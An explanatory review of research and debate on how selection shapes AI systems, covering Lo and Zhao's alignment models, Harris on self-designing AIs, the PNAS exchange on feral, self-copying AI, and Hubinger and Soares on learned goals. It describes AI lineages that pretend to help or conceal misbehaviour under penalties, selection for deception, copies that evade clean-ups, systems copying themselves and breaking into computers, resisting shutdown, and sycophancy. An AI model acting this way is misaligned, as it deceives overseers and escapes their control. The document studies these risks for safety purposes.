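The advantage of helping is small in this example. A lineage with the best share and no restoration capacity of its own makes 1.4% fewer copies in a normal cycle than one that never helps, but has about three times as many copies after a failure. Over time, it gains about 1% per cycle on the other lineage. If it started as 1% of the population, it would need at least 470 cycles on average to match the other's size, or nearly 120 years at three months per cycle.

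Rewarding helpfulness in normal times is much more effective than waiting for a disaster to reward it. With the same accuracy and cost, a reward worth 6.25% of an instance's output is enough to make full alignment the fastest-growing policy, because 0.8 × 0.0625 equals the cost of 0.05.

### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage can also spend its earnings on its own backups. Whichever kind of protection is better value completely replaces the other. In the example, a lineage that depends on people spends about 1.4% of its normal output on helping them. If backups became slightly better value, it would still spend about 1.4% on protection, but none of it would go to people.

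Growth in the AI population can have the same effect, even if nobody has built better backups. If people can restore only a limited number of instances, each instance can expect less help as the population grows. When AI can keep growing without any human help, selection eventually eliminates helping permanently. This applies to repairs that use up labour or hardware. A software patch can fix any number of copies, so its value to each copy need not fall as the population grows.

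The human side of the bargain is fragile too. Checking which systems were helpful takes effort, but people who don't check may enjoy the benefits anyway. Lo and Zhao model this with two hereditary types of human, those who check and those who don't. If the benefits go equally to everyone, the checkers have fewer descendants and die out, and AI alignment disappears with them. If checkers keep some of the benefit, checking can spread, but only once enough people do it to make the AIs helpful.

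The free-rider problem is real, but the genetics is far-fetched. People don't inherit a habit of auditing software, and many AI generations would pass before human evolution made any difference. Governments already use taxes to pay for food inspectors and air accident investigators because few people would pay for them individually. This part of the model is more convincing as an argument for funding AI evaluation through taxes too than as a forecast.

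### When some help is too little

Selection may favour some alignment but less than humans need. In the model, aligned AI activity speeds up human population growth and self-directed activity slows it down. Both effects get stronger as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If AI's influence can grow without limit, the share of aligned activity that humans need is

harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

where "harm" is the effect of a unit of self-directed activity and "benefit" that of a unit of aligned activity. If the two are equal, half of all AI activity has to be aligned. In the example where AI has a tenth of humans' restoration capacity, selection favours a share of only 0.16. That is too little if self-directed activity does more than about 18% as much harm as aligned activity does good. Provided that AIs can also outgrow humans without human help, the human population then shrinks toward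 zero.

In the model, AIs that can't restore themselves at all don't drive humans to extinction. As the number of people falls, they restore fewer AI instances, so the next failures reduce the AI population and the human population recovers. The AIs' complete dependence therefore gives people some protection even when it produces too little help.

Where AI can restore itself, the outcome may depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions and different random failures, assuming that a larger human population could restore more AIs. In one run, five failures in the first human generation helped humans by slowing the AIs down long enough for the human population to grow and make helping them worthwhile. In another run with only one failure, the AIs multiplied faster and humans declined toward zero. Humans came out ahead within ten generations in 52% of the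 runs.

All these results concern the number of people, not how well their lives go, and the model leaves out any welfare AIs might have.

### What penalties select for

People can also penalise AI directly. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that removes a fraction of the copies of any instance that people judge to be self-directed. A lineage can accept the penalty, help people, pretend to help, or copy itself somewhere beyond human control. In their example, helping reduces output by 10%, pretending by 15% and escaping by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of helpful instances and 10% of openly self-directed ones, and they never catch the pretenders. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what it would be with no lost output or penalties.

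| Penalty | Self-directed | Helping | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Helping grows fastest when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Harsher penalties backfire because evaluators sometimes punish helpful instances by mistake. Developers have seen something similar in training, where real models learned to conceal misbehaviour in response to penalties.

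This is a stronger argument for accurate evaluation than for lenient penalties. If the error rate in the example fell below about 5.5%, no penalty would be too harsh. But if pretending took less effort than helping, helping would not be the best policy under any penalty.

Reliable AI could even weaken people's ability to impose penalties. Imposing them requires people who can manage without AI, but maintaining the skills to do so takes effort and is useful mainly when AI fails. As failures become rarer, selection favours fewer people maintaining those skills.

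Alignment that people established through control may not last once the control ends. Suppose helping reduces an AI lineage's fitness by 5% in each AI cycle, there are 50 cycles in a human generation, and people no longer favour helpful systems. A fully aligned lineage then shrinks by a factor of about 13 relative to a self-directed one within one human generation, because 0.95^50 is about 0.077.

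The decline is slower if people keep favouring helpful systems. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share was still at least 87% during the first human generation after control ended, but its long-run levels were 48%, 38% and 20%. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. Good behaviour soon after control ends is therefore weak evidence of how aligned the population will be in the long run.

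### AIs that design their successors

In Lo and Zhao's model, instances pass on their policy unchanged. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) instead considers programs that write their own successors, which may have little in common with them. Humans control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants get, but they don't control the designs. Harris represents this as an endlessly branching tree because a lineage almost never returns to an earlier design.

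Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If each program designs a slightly worse successor and there are no other branches, fitness falls forever. When lineages compete, success also depends on how good a program's successors are, so a mediocre program can beat an excellent one by designing better successors.

Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and produces only copies of itself, so a bad redesign can't destroy the fitness its lineage has already reached.

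This is good news only if fitness measures the right thing. Suppose evaluators give a system up to 8 points for being useful, and up to 2 more if it fools them. If the two abilities vary independently and their points are added together, only a system that is as useful and as deceptive as possible can score 10. Harris shows that, under these two conditions, selection maximises both usefulness and deception.

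He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of fooling people, though systems could still exploit flaws in the tests. Much of what people want from AI, such as sound advice about a difficult decision, would also be hard to test objectively. The result depends on deception carrying no penalty. If deceiving people made a system less useful, or evaluators shut down every deceiver they caught, the most deceptive system might not score highest. The model also leaves out AIs forming alliances and borrowing code from other lineages.

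### Finishing the task or following the rules

People often want an AI agent to finish a task and to follow rules while doing it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines what selection does when these aims conflict. Suppose people reward finishing the task in 80% of rounds and following the rule in the other 20%, and only instances that did what was rewarded leave copies. An instance that always finishes the task has the best chance of leaving copies, which is 80%. But a lineage of only such instances dies out the first time people reward following the rule. In the fastest-growing lineage, 80% of instances finish the task and 20% follow the rule, although the average instance has only a 68% chance of leaving copies.

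An automated test that rewards only finished tasks favours the lineage that always breaks the rule, so doing well in it doesn't show that an agent will behave well among people.

Giving the agent points for finishing the task and subtracting points for breaking the rule can fail if the weights are fixed, because a valuable enough task outweighs any rule. An agent that learns from experience how often people reward each action in each situation avoids this problem, because its choice depends on how often people rewarded the action, not on how much the task is worth.

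Later training can undo what such an agent has learned. Suppose people reward the rule 100 times in some situation, and a test environment then rewards only the task. It takes 100 rounds of testing before half the agent's copies break the rule, but someone who checks one copy per round will probably see a first violation within 12 rounds. If people had rewarded the rule 1,000 times, these figures would be 1,000 and 37. Long experience therefore protects against a complete reversal much better than against the first violation. If the agent gives recent experience more weight, it may have hardly any protection. In one example, it reverses within 7 rounds, however long people had rewarded the rule.

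Brennan and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks. After about 21 task-only rounds per situation, a network that kept retraining on its whole history broke a firm rule about 12% of the time. Networks that trained only on the latest example broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 rounds. They have proposed, but not run, the same experiment on a language model. They also point out that an agent learns whatever its environment rewards, so it would learn bad conduct just as effectively in a badly designed environment.

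### What the results depend on

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026), Chakraborty models humans and AI as linked through physical, psychological and social layers, with governance as a stabilising force, and looks for conditions in which the whole system settles into a steady balance. A system in this balance can still be open to invasion by a new lineage that takes the benefits and gives nothing back, which is the possibility Lo and Zhao study. Lo and Zhao also cite a 2020 model by Han and colleagues, in which AI developers, rather than AI systems, compete under safety regulation.

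The insurance argument depends on how alike the copies in a lineage are. Lo and Zhao assume that copies choose their actions independently, so that some help while others don't. In an appendix they consider the opposite case, in which all copies do the same thing in each cycle. The lineage can then no longer spread its risk, so selection favours either full alignment or none. With the numbers in the worked example and no AI restoration capacity, the favoured share drops from 0.28 to zero. The appendix's assumption may be more realistic, because copies of one model often respond to the same situation in the same way.

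The argument for helping also requires failures to hit all instances at once. If they hit instances separately, the lineage with the highest arithmetic average growth would spread, and helping would disappear from the worked example unless human restoration produced more than three times as many copies as a normal cycle. Brennan, Lo and Zhao's result changes in the same direction. When only half of the rounds bring a reward common to all copies, the best share for the task rises from 80% to 88%, and when none do, it rises to 100%.

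The model also assumes that people judge each instance by its own behaviour. They restore the instances that were helpful, but those instances pass on the policy of the whole lineage, which in the worked example is self-directed 72% of the time. People who kept records would probably notice this and judge the lineage instead. A lineage might then have to be aligned much more of the time to earn their help.

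Some conclusions survive these changes. Helping that has a cost can't spread unless the helpers get something that others don't, and rewarding apparent helpfulness favours any cheaper way of producing the appearance. Where the thresholds lie is a different matter, because nobody has measured the numbers that determine them:

- how often a failure would wipe out every instance that nobody restored
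- how much helping people costs an AI lineage in lost copies
- how accurately people and companies favour systems that really helped
- how well AI systems could recover without people
- how much aligned and self-directed activity would change human population growth

Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration, assuming that AI couldn't restore itself and that its influence could grow without limit. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4% of the combinations. When people also gave rewards worth 20% of an instance's output, the figure rose to 36.4%. The increase shows how much the outcome in the model depends on whether people reward helpful systems in normal times. The percentages are not probabilities of survival, because they depend on the ranges chosen.

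## Domesticated animals, cultures and markets as guides to AI

Lo and Zhao's results depend heavily on how accurately people favour helpful AI systems, which nobody has measured. But people have been selecting dogs, customs and machines for centuries, and the outcomes give some idea of what to expect. In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development has so far been more like dog breeding than like evolution in the wild. If they are right, selection alone is no reason to expect AI systems to be selfish.

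### More and less Darwinian processes

Lewontin's conditions divide populations into those that can evolve by natural selection and those that can't. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith replaced this division with a scale. At the top are processes that can produce useful new structures, and at the bottom are marginal cases that only loosely resemble them. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five properties that help to place a population on the scale:

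- how accurately offspring inherit their parents' traits
- how much individuals vary
- how much they compete with one another
- whether small changes in a trait make only small differences to fitness
- how far success depends on an individual's own features, such as long legs, and not on accidents, such as lightning

A population can also move down the scale, a change Godfrey-Smith calls "de-Darwinizing". The cells in an animal's body still divide and die at different rates, but even a vigorous skin cell can't leave descendants in the next generation of animals. Copies of a commercial AI model are in a similar position, because the company decides how many to run and when to stop them, and a single copy's behaviour has little effect on those decisions.

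Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with strongly Darwinian evolution in several other ways.

| | Strongly Darwinian evolution | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly come from random errors and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly come from engineers, who have some idea of what a change will do |
| Size of changes | Usually small | Sometimes very large, including complete redesigns |
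| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From earlier versions and also from competitors' systems |
| Selection | Nobody plans it | People choose which systems to build, release and keep |

When competitors borrow each other's ideas, a lineage benefits less from having a good idea first. If every company can copy a new method within months, the inventor's systems gain only a brief advantage.

Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on the last row, which is not among O'Connor's five properties, though Godfrey-Smith calls his own list incomplete. O'Connor doubts that anyone could measure a population's place on the scale. In one population, small changes might always have moderate effects, while in another they might have no effect half the time and drastic effects the other half. The two could have the same average effect and still evolve very differently. The scale is therefore useful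 for organising a comparison, but not for measuring how Darwinian AI development is overall.

### Dogs and their breeders

Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed by themselves have gone feral.

Commercial AI systems are domesticated in this sense. GPT-4 didn't give rise to GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Some developers use programs that evolve, but they still decide which ones to run, change or delete.

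Domestication can produce the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly because owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding.

Boudry and Friederich's main objection to Hendrycks is that his argument works only because "natural selection" changes its meaning halfway through. He first shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but dog breeding meets them too. He then relies on the observation that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, which is true mainly of blind selection, which nobody steers.

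The charge is fair, but it doesn't address Hendrycks's point that competition can force people's choices. A breeder who chooses gentle dogs doesn't risk losing a war to one who chooses fierce dogs. An army or a company choosing an AI agent may have less freedom, so the disagreement is about what competition makes people choose.

Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People bred some dogs to fight, and a few have attacked their owners. An army could likewise develop AI systems to kill as efficiently as possible, and these systems would count as domesticated as long as people decided which ones to copy.

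Domestication doesn't guarantee animals a good life. Darwin wrote that "Man selects only for his own good". People and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of all mammals, so cattle and pigs are extremely fit in the biological sense, but fitness doesn't measure how well they live. If AI systems could suffer, selecting them for usefulness would not prevent it.

Darwin also described "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best without intending to change the breed. Boudry and Friederich mention it only briefly, but quite a lot of AI development may be unconscious selection. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry says that companies, regulators and customers have pushed AI systems to be obedient and helpful, "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". Probably nobody intended to make them sycophantic, but people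 can control which systems get copied without knowing which traits they are selecting.

Unlike a dog, a capable AI might also work out what its breeders are looking for, and if it were selfish, it could behave well until people had chosen it. Boudry and Friederich accept this, but reply that it assumes the AI is already selfish, so it can't explain how selection made it selfish. For that, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their developers ever noticing and selecting against it. This reply is a reasonable defence of their claim about natural selection, but it is less reassuring about AI, because instrumental reasoning or faulty training could make an AI selfish in the first place, and they deliberately leave the instrumental argument aside.

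### Memes, and who steers a culture

Culture also evolves, through processes that range from almost blind to carefully planned. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture that people copy from one another, such as a tune or a belief. Some memes spread even though they harm the people who hold them. A superstition can last for centuries without helping anyone who believes it, as long as believers keep teaching it to others.

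Boudry and Friederich think it helps to look at such cases from the meme's point of view, because nobody planned them. This helps less when somebody is doing the choosing. For example, it is simpler to say that people like cocker spaniels' floppy ears than to say that the spaniels' genes trick breeders into copying them by producing those ears.

Over the past few centuries, people have taken more control of their culture by codifying laws, tidying up languages and redesigning musical instruments. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the de-Darwinizing of culture. Boudry and Friederich tentatively expect the trend to continue, with blind selection mattering less as intelligence increases. They ask why superintelligent AIs would let such a clumsy process shape them when they could design their own successors.

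One possible answer is that the AIs might have no choice. Each AI could plan its successors carefully without any of them controlling the competition. American and Soviet engineers planned every weapon in the nuclear arms race, but the race still put both countries in more danger than either wanted. Bostrom uses the same difficulty to argue for a single world authority.

Planning also benefits the people who do it, but not necessarily everyone else. Boudry gives the example of tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. Cigarettes are fully domesticated products, but they have done more harm than most superstitions.

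### When competition made a technology safer

Markets also meet Lewontin's conditions. Products differ, new ones descend from old ones, and customers' choices determine which product lines continue. Hendrycks expects this kind of competition to make AI more dangerous, so Boudry and Friederich examine how it affected two earlier technologies that could kill people.

Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely. Boudry and Friederich credit better physics and engineering, national and international rules, and passengers who care about safety. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious failures in the airline's security. Expensive legal settlements contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

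Safety standards for nuclear power rose, although some early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode them. Nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of energy than most other sources, even including accidents and waste. The record on nuclear weapons is more mixed. Some countries used help with civilian reactors to support weapons programmes, but others gave up weapons in return for such help.

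Competition can reward airline safety because passengers choose the airline and suffer in a crash themselves, and everyone hears about a crash the same day. People who buy electricity can't tell which reactor it came from, and an accident mostly harms those who live nearby, so the pressure for safe reactors came mainly from governments. Boudry and Friederich mention analysts who think the rules became excessive and held the nuclear industry back. If those analysts are right, the safety measures made nuclear power less competitive and survived because the law required them.

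Cigarettes fit the same pattern. Smokers choose the product and suffer the harm, but the harm comes decades later, when many are addicted. Competition seems to make a product safer when buyers bear the danger, can see it early and are free to buy something else. When other people bear the danger, someone has to make the seller pay for the harm before competition will make the product safer.

AI meets these conditions for some dangers but not others. Customers will notice if their AI agent deletes the wrong files, and may change supplier, but if it cheats a stranger they may never find out, or may be pleased with the profit. The worst dangers, such as losing control of AI, would fall on everyone, including people who never used it. Air safety also improved because investigators could learn from each crash and apply the lesson to later flights, which wouldn't be possible after a large enough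 AI disaster.

Boudry and Friederich themselves discuss two further differences. Reactor inspectors can list the main ways a reactor fails, such as losing its coolant, and check for each one, but a general-purpose AI can fail or be misused in far more ways, some of which nobody has thought of yet.

The other difference is that engineers understand aircraft and reactors much better than large AI models. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. They concede that this sometimes went wrong, as when potato breeders accidentally produced poisonous varieties. They also argue that neither difference gives selfish systems an advantage, even if both make AI harder to keep safe. That is true as long as selfishness itself gives a system no advantage, but if it does, people can't select against it without being able to detect it.

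### Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry have since argued that this picture is too comforting. In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, they warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current research. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry co-wrote the book that made major evolutionary transitions a standard topic in biology.

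They distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans keep control of reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which they don't. They expect an ecosystem to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as happened in the 1990s in Tierra, a computer world of self-copying programs. They consider the breeder scenario less dangerous but doubt it will last.

Their main reason is that farmers bred animals for milk, meat and wool, which don't help an animal escape, while AI developers select for intelligence. People control other species through greater intelligence. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute (the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), thousands of years of breeding made livestock easier to control, while selection for intelligence will make AI better at deceiving people and escaping.

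Boudry answers that developers have improved chess programs for decades, and that the programs now beat every human player yet are no harder to control. This shows that skill at one task doesn't make a program try to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. The worry is about systems that can write software, use the internet and persuade people, because these abilities would help a system escape, whatever its goal.

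An AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to do harm. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes another of Müller and colleagues' examples, cyanobacteria, which made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life when they began releasing oxygen. AI systems that kept copying themselves could similarly take energy and materials that people need without being hostile to people.

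Müller and colleagues also expect AI to evolve much faster than animals do. An AI can pass on what it has learned, and it can search public libraries for useful code instead of relying on lucky mutations. They compare this to bacteria, which can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other species. Boudry and Friederich cite the same kind of borrowing as a reason to call AI development less Darwinian. Both descriptions are accurate, because borrowing blurs the lines of descent and also lets useful traits spread quickly.

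Müller and colleagues therefore propose requiring human approval before any system can deploy or host itself, and keeping records of where each modified model came from. They would also license developers and routinely test systems for deception, so that deceptive systems are at a disadvantage. Their institute goes further in its statement, saying that central human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete".

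The demand for complete control comes from the concern that imperfect control selects for AI systems that can evade it. Suppose AI systems are copying themselves across the internet, and one copy in 10,000 has a trait that makes it harder to find. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones, and the survivors then multiply at the same rate. Resistant copies make up 0.5% of the population after one clean-up, 20% after two and 93% after three. A clean-up that deleted every copy would prevent this selection.

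The same goes for the proposed tests for deception, which would have to keep improving. Complete central control would have major drawbacks too. It would probably end open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and it would give great power to whoever was in charge.

### Many breeders or an ecosystem

Boudry condensed his criticisms into a commentary for PNAS, which published it in July 2026 with a reply from Müller and colleagues. One main dispute is about who controls AI reproduction now. In a passage Boudry quotes from their April article, Müller and colleagues say that with open weights, countless users and competitors shape which models spread, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

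Boudry replies that having many breeders is not the same as having none. Thousands of people who had never met produced the crops and dog breeds of the Middle Ages. Their tastes differed, so they bred dogs for many different traits. He thinks variety among AI users likewise makes it less likely that every AI lineage will turn out selfish.

He is right about the average lineage, but one lineage is enough for an escape. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of releasing a system that could copy itself without help, the probability of at least one release in a year would be 63%. A company also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas a farmer can slaughter a dangerous herd.

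Müller and colleagues add that selection continues after a model leaves its developer. A company may choose a docile model, but a social media platform may then favour versions that keep people scrolling, and criminals may favour versions that get past filters. Boudry says this is still breeding, done by people with bad intentions, and compares it to the tobacco industry.

The harm such a system does is much the same whether a greedy company or blind selection produced it, but the origin matters more for the remedy. Governments can tax, sue or regulate a company, as they did with tobacco, but a population of self-copying programs has no owner to sue.

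### Deception and hidden faults

Müller and colleagues also say that AI systems already deceive people, and that this undermines selection by humans because people can't tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks it is premature to conclude that the systems are deceptive. Language models learn from human writing, so a model writing a story about a rogue AI will produce what a rogue AI might say, just as it will produce declarations of love when writing a romance. He adds that companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception currently lowers a model's fitness.

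In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that the origin of deception doesn't matter much. Whether it evolved or came from training, it gives an AI influence over people, which the AI could use to gain other abilities, including the ability to copy itself. In a later essay, Boudry repeats that a model has no interests of its own that deception could serve, but he accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

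Müller and colleagues have the stronger argument about selection. People choose models by what they say and do, so false answers mislead people whether or not the model has interests. Retraining also removes only the deception that developers notice.

The reply also argues that as AI systems become more complex, evaluators can judge them only by their behaviour, which makes rare but disastrous failures hard to find. Boudry again answers that dog breeders were in the same position. They were, but on a smaller scale, because a bad-tempered dog can bite only the people it meets, while a fault in a model is present in every copy. Suppose the fault appears once in a million uses. A test of 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a billion uses would then produce about 1,000 failures.

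### What would happen after an escape

Boudry's main precedent for feral AI is the computer virus. Hackers have been writing viruses for decades, and some viruses change their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always caught up before a virus infected every computer. He expects a similar contest with feral AI, in which people would use docile AIs to hunt the feral ones. He also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that predators rarely eat all their prey.

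In their article, Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as only marginally Darwinian, because the copies don't vary. The contest between viruses and defenders has therefore mostly been between human programmers, so we can learn little from this precedent about programs that could improve by themselves. Experience with organisms that do evolve is less encouraging. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry notes that people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox.

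The comparison with parasites also holds only while feral AIs need people to supply electricity and repair machines. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, so its dependence protects the host species. Once feral AIs no longer needed people, they would be more like a species competing for the same land. Boudry mentions in a footnote that early humans hunted several large animals to extinction, but he replies that those animals were far less intelligent than people, whereas feral AIs would face domesticated AIs. His optimism therefore depends on the domesticated AIs being loyal and at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

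The first feral AIs would also inherit some traits from their domesticated ancestors. One reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Inherited friendliness could make these AIs fairly harmless at first, but it wouldn't necessarily last. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, helpfulness declined gradually after human control ended.

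### How close uncontrolled replication is

Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how near the danger is. They say some current research is moving toward an ecosystem, and mention the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites itself and keeps some of the new versions. Boudry points out that its designers chose the programming tests that determine which versions can produce others.

Boudry also objects to Müller and colleagues' question whether AI is approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", because the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage that had spread among wild animals for a very long time, while AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant instead that scientists knew before the pandemic how animal diseases could reach people, and that stricter rules could have made such transmission less likely. Boudry doubts that anyone had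 identified every route, and says it will be just as hard to predict which feral AIs will cause trouble.

The evidence about replication has changed quickly. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April article said that no known AI agent was capable of full self-replication. In July, Müller and colleagues cited tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and broke into other computers to do so. They accept that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but say that they could let uncontrolled evolution begin. Besides copying itself, a feral lineage would have to keep finding computing power and avoid deletion, and its copies would have to vary in ways that they passed on.

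Boudry also believes that animal-like drives would take thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection to appear. That may be true of a population that starts from nothing, as life did. But an escaped AI would start with whatever skills its developers gave it, so it could do harm long before evolution added anything.

Since nobody knows how close the danger is, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution has often caused harm. Opposition to nuclear power led people to burn more coal and gas, and the resulting air pollution killed tens of thousands. Several countries suspended a Covid-19 vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine.

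These examples are a good argument against stopping AI development whenever someone can imagine a disaster. They are a much weaker argument against banning the release of AI agents that copy themselves without permission, because stopping a vaccine would lead to deaths, while few people would miss an AI that nobody can switch off.

### What both sides accept

Boudry supports such a ban, and he agrees with Müller and colleagues on several other points. The two sides accept that selection can work on software as well as on living things, and that breeding and uncontrolled evolution lead to different results even though both meet Lewontin's conditions. They think evolving AI could become dangerous before it matches human intelligence, and that AI systems that reproduced without human control could become selfish and very hard to remove. Boudry even thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually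 go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how soon this might happen and how bad it would be.

Neither side says exactly where breeding ends and an ecosystem begins. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, propose that regulators examine five things:

1. whether a system can start new copies of itself
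2. whether changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code carry over to later versions
3. whether it can produce such changes, for example by rewriting its own code
4. what determines which versions survive, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection
5. what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots

The first four of these together form an evolutionary loop, and the fifth affects how far it could spread. Rana and Singh would require developers of powerful agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, and would forbid agents to rent cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision. Their test applies to the whole setup around a model, so the same model could pass in one product and fail in another. It doesn't measure whether the surviving versions are good for people, which regulators would have to check separately.

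## What human evolution suggests about the goals training produces

Even if people control which AI systems get copied, training may still give those systems goals that nobody chose. People who worry about this most often cite human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people want food, sex, status, friendship and music, and many use contraception to have sex without having children.

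The human appetites for food and sex are proxy goals that reliably led to children until people became clever enough to get the pleasure without reproducing. A trained model might likewise behave well only as long as pursuing its own proxy goals also earns a high score.

### Purposes and goals

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the comparison to explain their definitions, beginning with the difference between a thing's purpose and its goal. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, because someone looked for a design that would do this, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. In their sense, a system has a goal only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. A plant is more like the bottle cap, since it only carries out responses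 that selection has shaped, whereas a human brain can compare plans and choose one that no ancestor tried.

Training is also a search, in this case for weights that score well. If the resulting model makes and compares plans of its own, it has an objective distinct from the training score. Developers choose the score but not the model's objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores. Suppose they train an agent to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get identical scores. In a new maze with a blue door and a red box, the second agent will go to the box as skilfully as it used to find doors.

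Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching a model's objective to the score "inner alignment", and the problem of choosing a score that reflects what the developers want "outer alignment". Developers can solve one without solving the other. If people give high ratings to answers that flatter them, a model that learns to flatter has matched the score, but the score does not reflect what the developers want.

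They conclude from evolution only that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce planners who want another, as when a person decides not to have children. In a footnote they say they don't expect the comparison to stand up to intense scrutiny, and offer it only as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". They don't infer how often the same thing would happen with AI, and they say researchers have a very poor understanding of when training produces a model with its own objective.

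### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, draws on the same history in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He points out that people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, because the general intelligence they had evolved for other reasons was enough. He expects that some AI will likewise become able to master physics, bioengineering and psychology far beyond anything in its training. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the AI's good behaviour will not carry over.

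Soares's reason is that false beliefs make plans fail whatever the goal, so many kinds of training push a model toward the same sound ways of thinking. Nothing comparable pushes it toward the goals its developers prefer. Once the model can reason well, instrumental convergence also gives it a motive to resist some of the behaviour it has learned, such as letting people switch it off.

He imagines a company that trains an AI in many video games. The AI learns to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. After the AI makes its leap, its training against wishful thinking still works, because clear thinking is useful everywhere, but it is no longer willing to be shut down.

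Good behaviour in today's models does little to reassure Soares. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make a cleverer chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger and eat only to maximise its fitness. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late. He says he could change his mind if he had a better theory of intelligence, or if he saw AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he can't specify those levels in advance. Since he discounts most of the evidence from current models, his prediction depends on human evolution far more than anything in Hubinger and colleagues' paper does.

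### From squirrels to superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that any AI grown by methods like today's would end up with strange goals that nobody intended, and that a superintelligence pursuing such goals would wipe out humanity as a side effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the first step with squirrels in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and have young in spring, but it would need a brain that understood winter, hunger and mating. Selection produced an urge to hide nuts long before it could have produced such a brain. The urge works rather badly. In the few studies they mention, squirrels lost more than 70% of their nuts, apparently because they forgot where they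 had put them.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the human taste for sugar as a proxy for a proxy. Sweetness was a sign of nutrition, and nutrition helped people have children, so either link could break. They think gradient descent, like evolution, reinforces whatever improves behaviour soonest. They cite chatbots that flatter their users, sometimes so much that they feed a user's psychosis, and suggest that these systems have something like a squirrel's urge to store nuts.

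Flattery is a weaker example of an alien goal than it looks because training often rewarded it, as proponents of the claim acknowledge. It shows that developers chose a poor score for training, not that a model acquired a goal its training never rewarded. The claim that training produces alien goals needs examples of unrewarded goals too.

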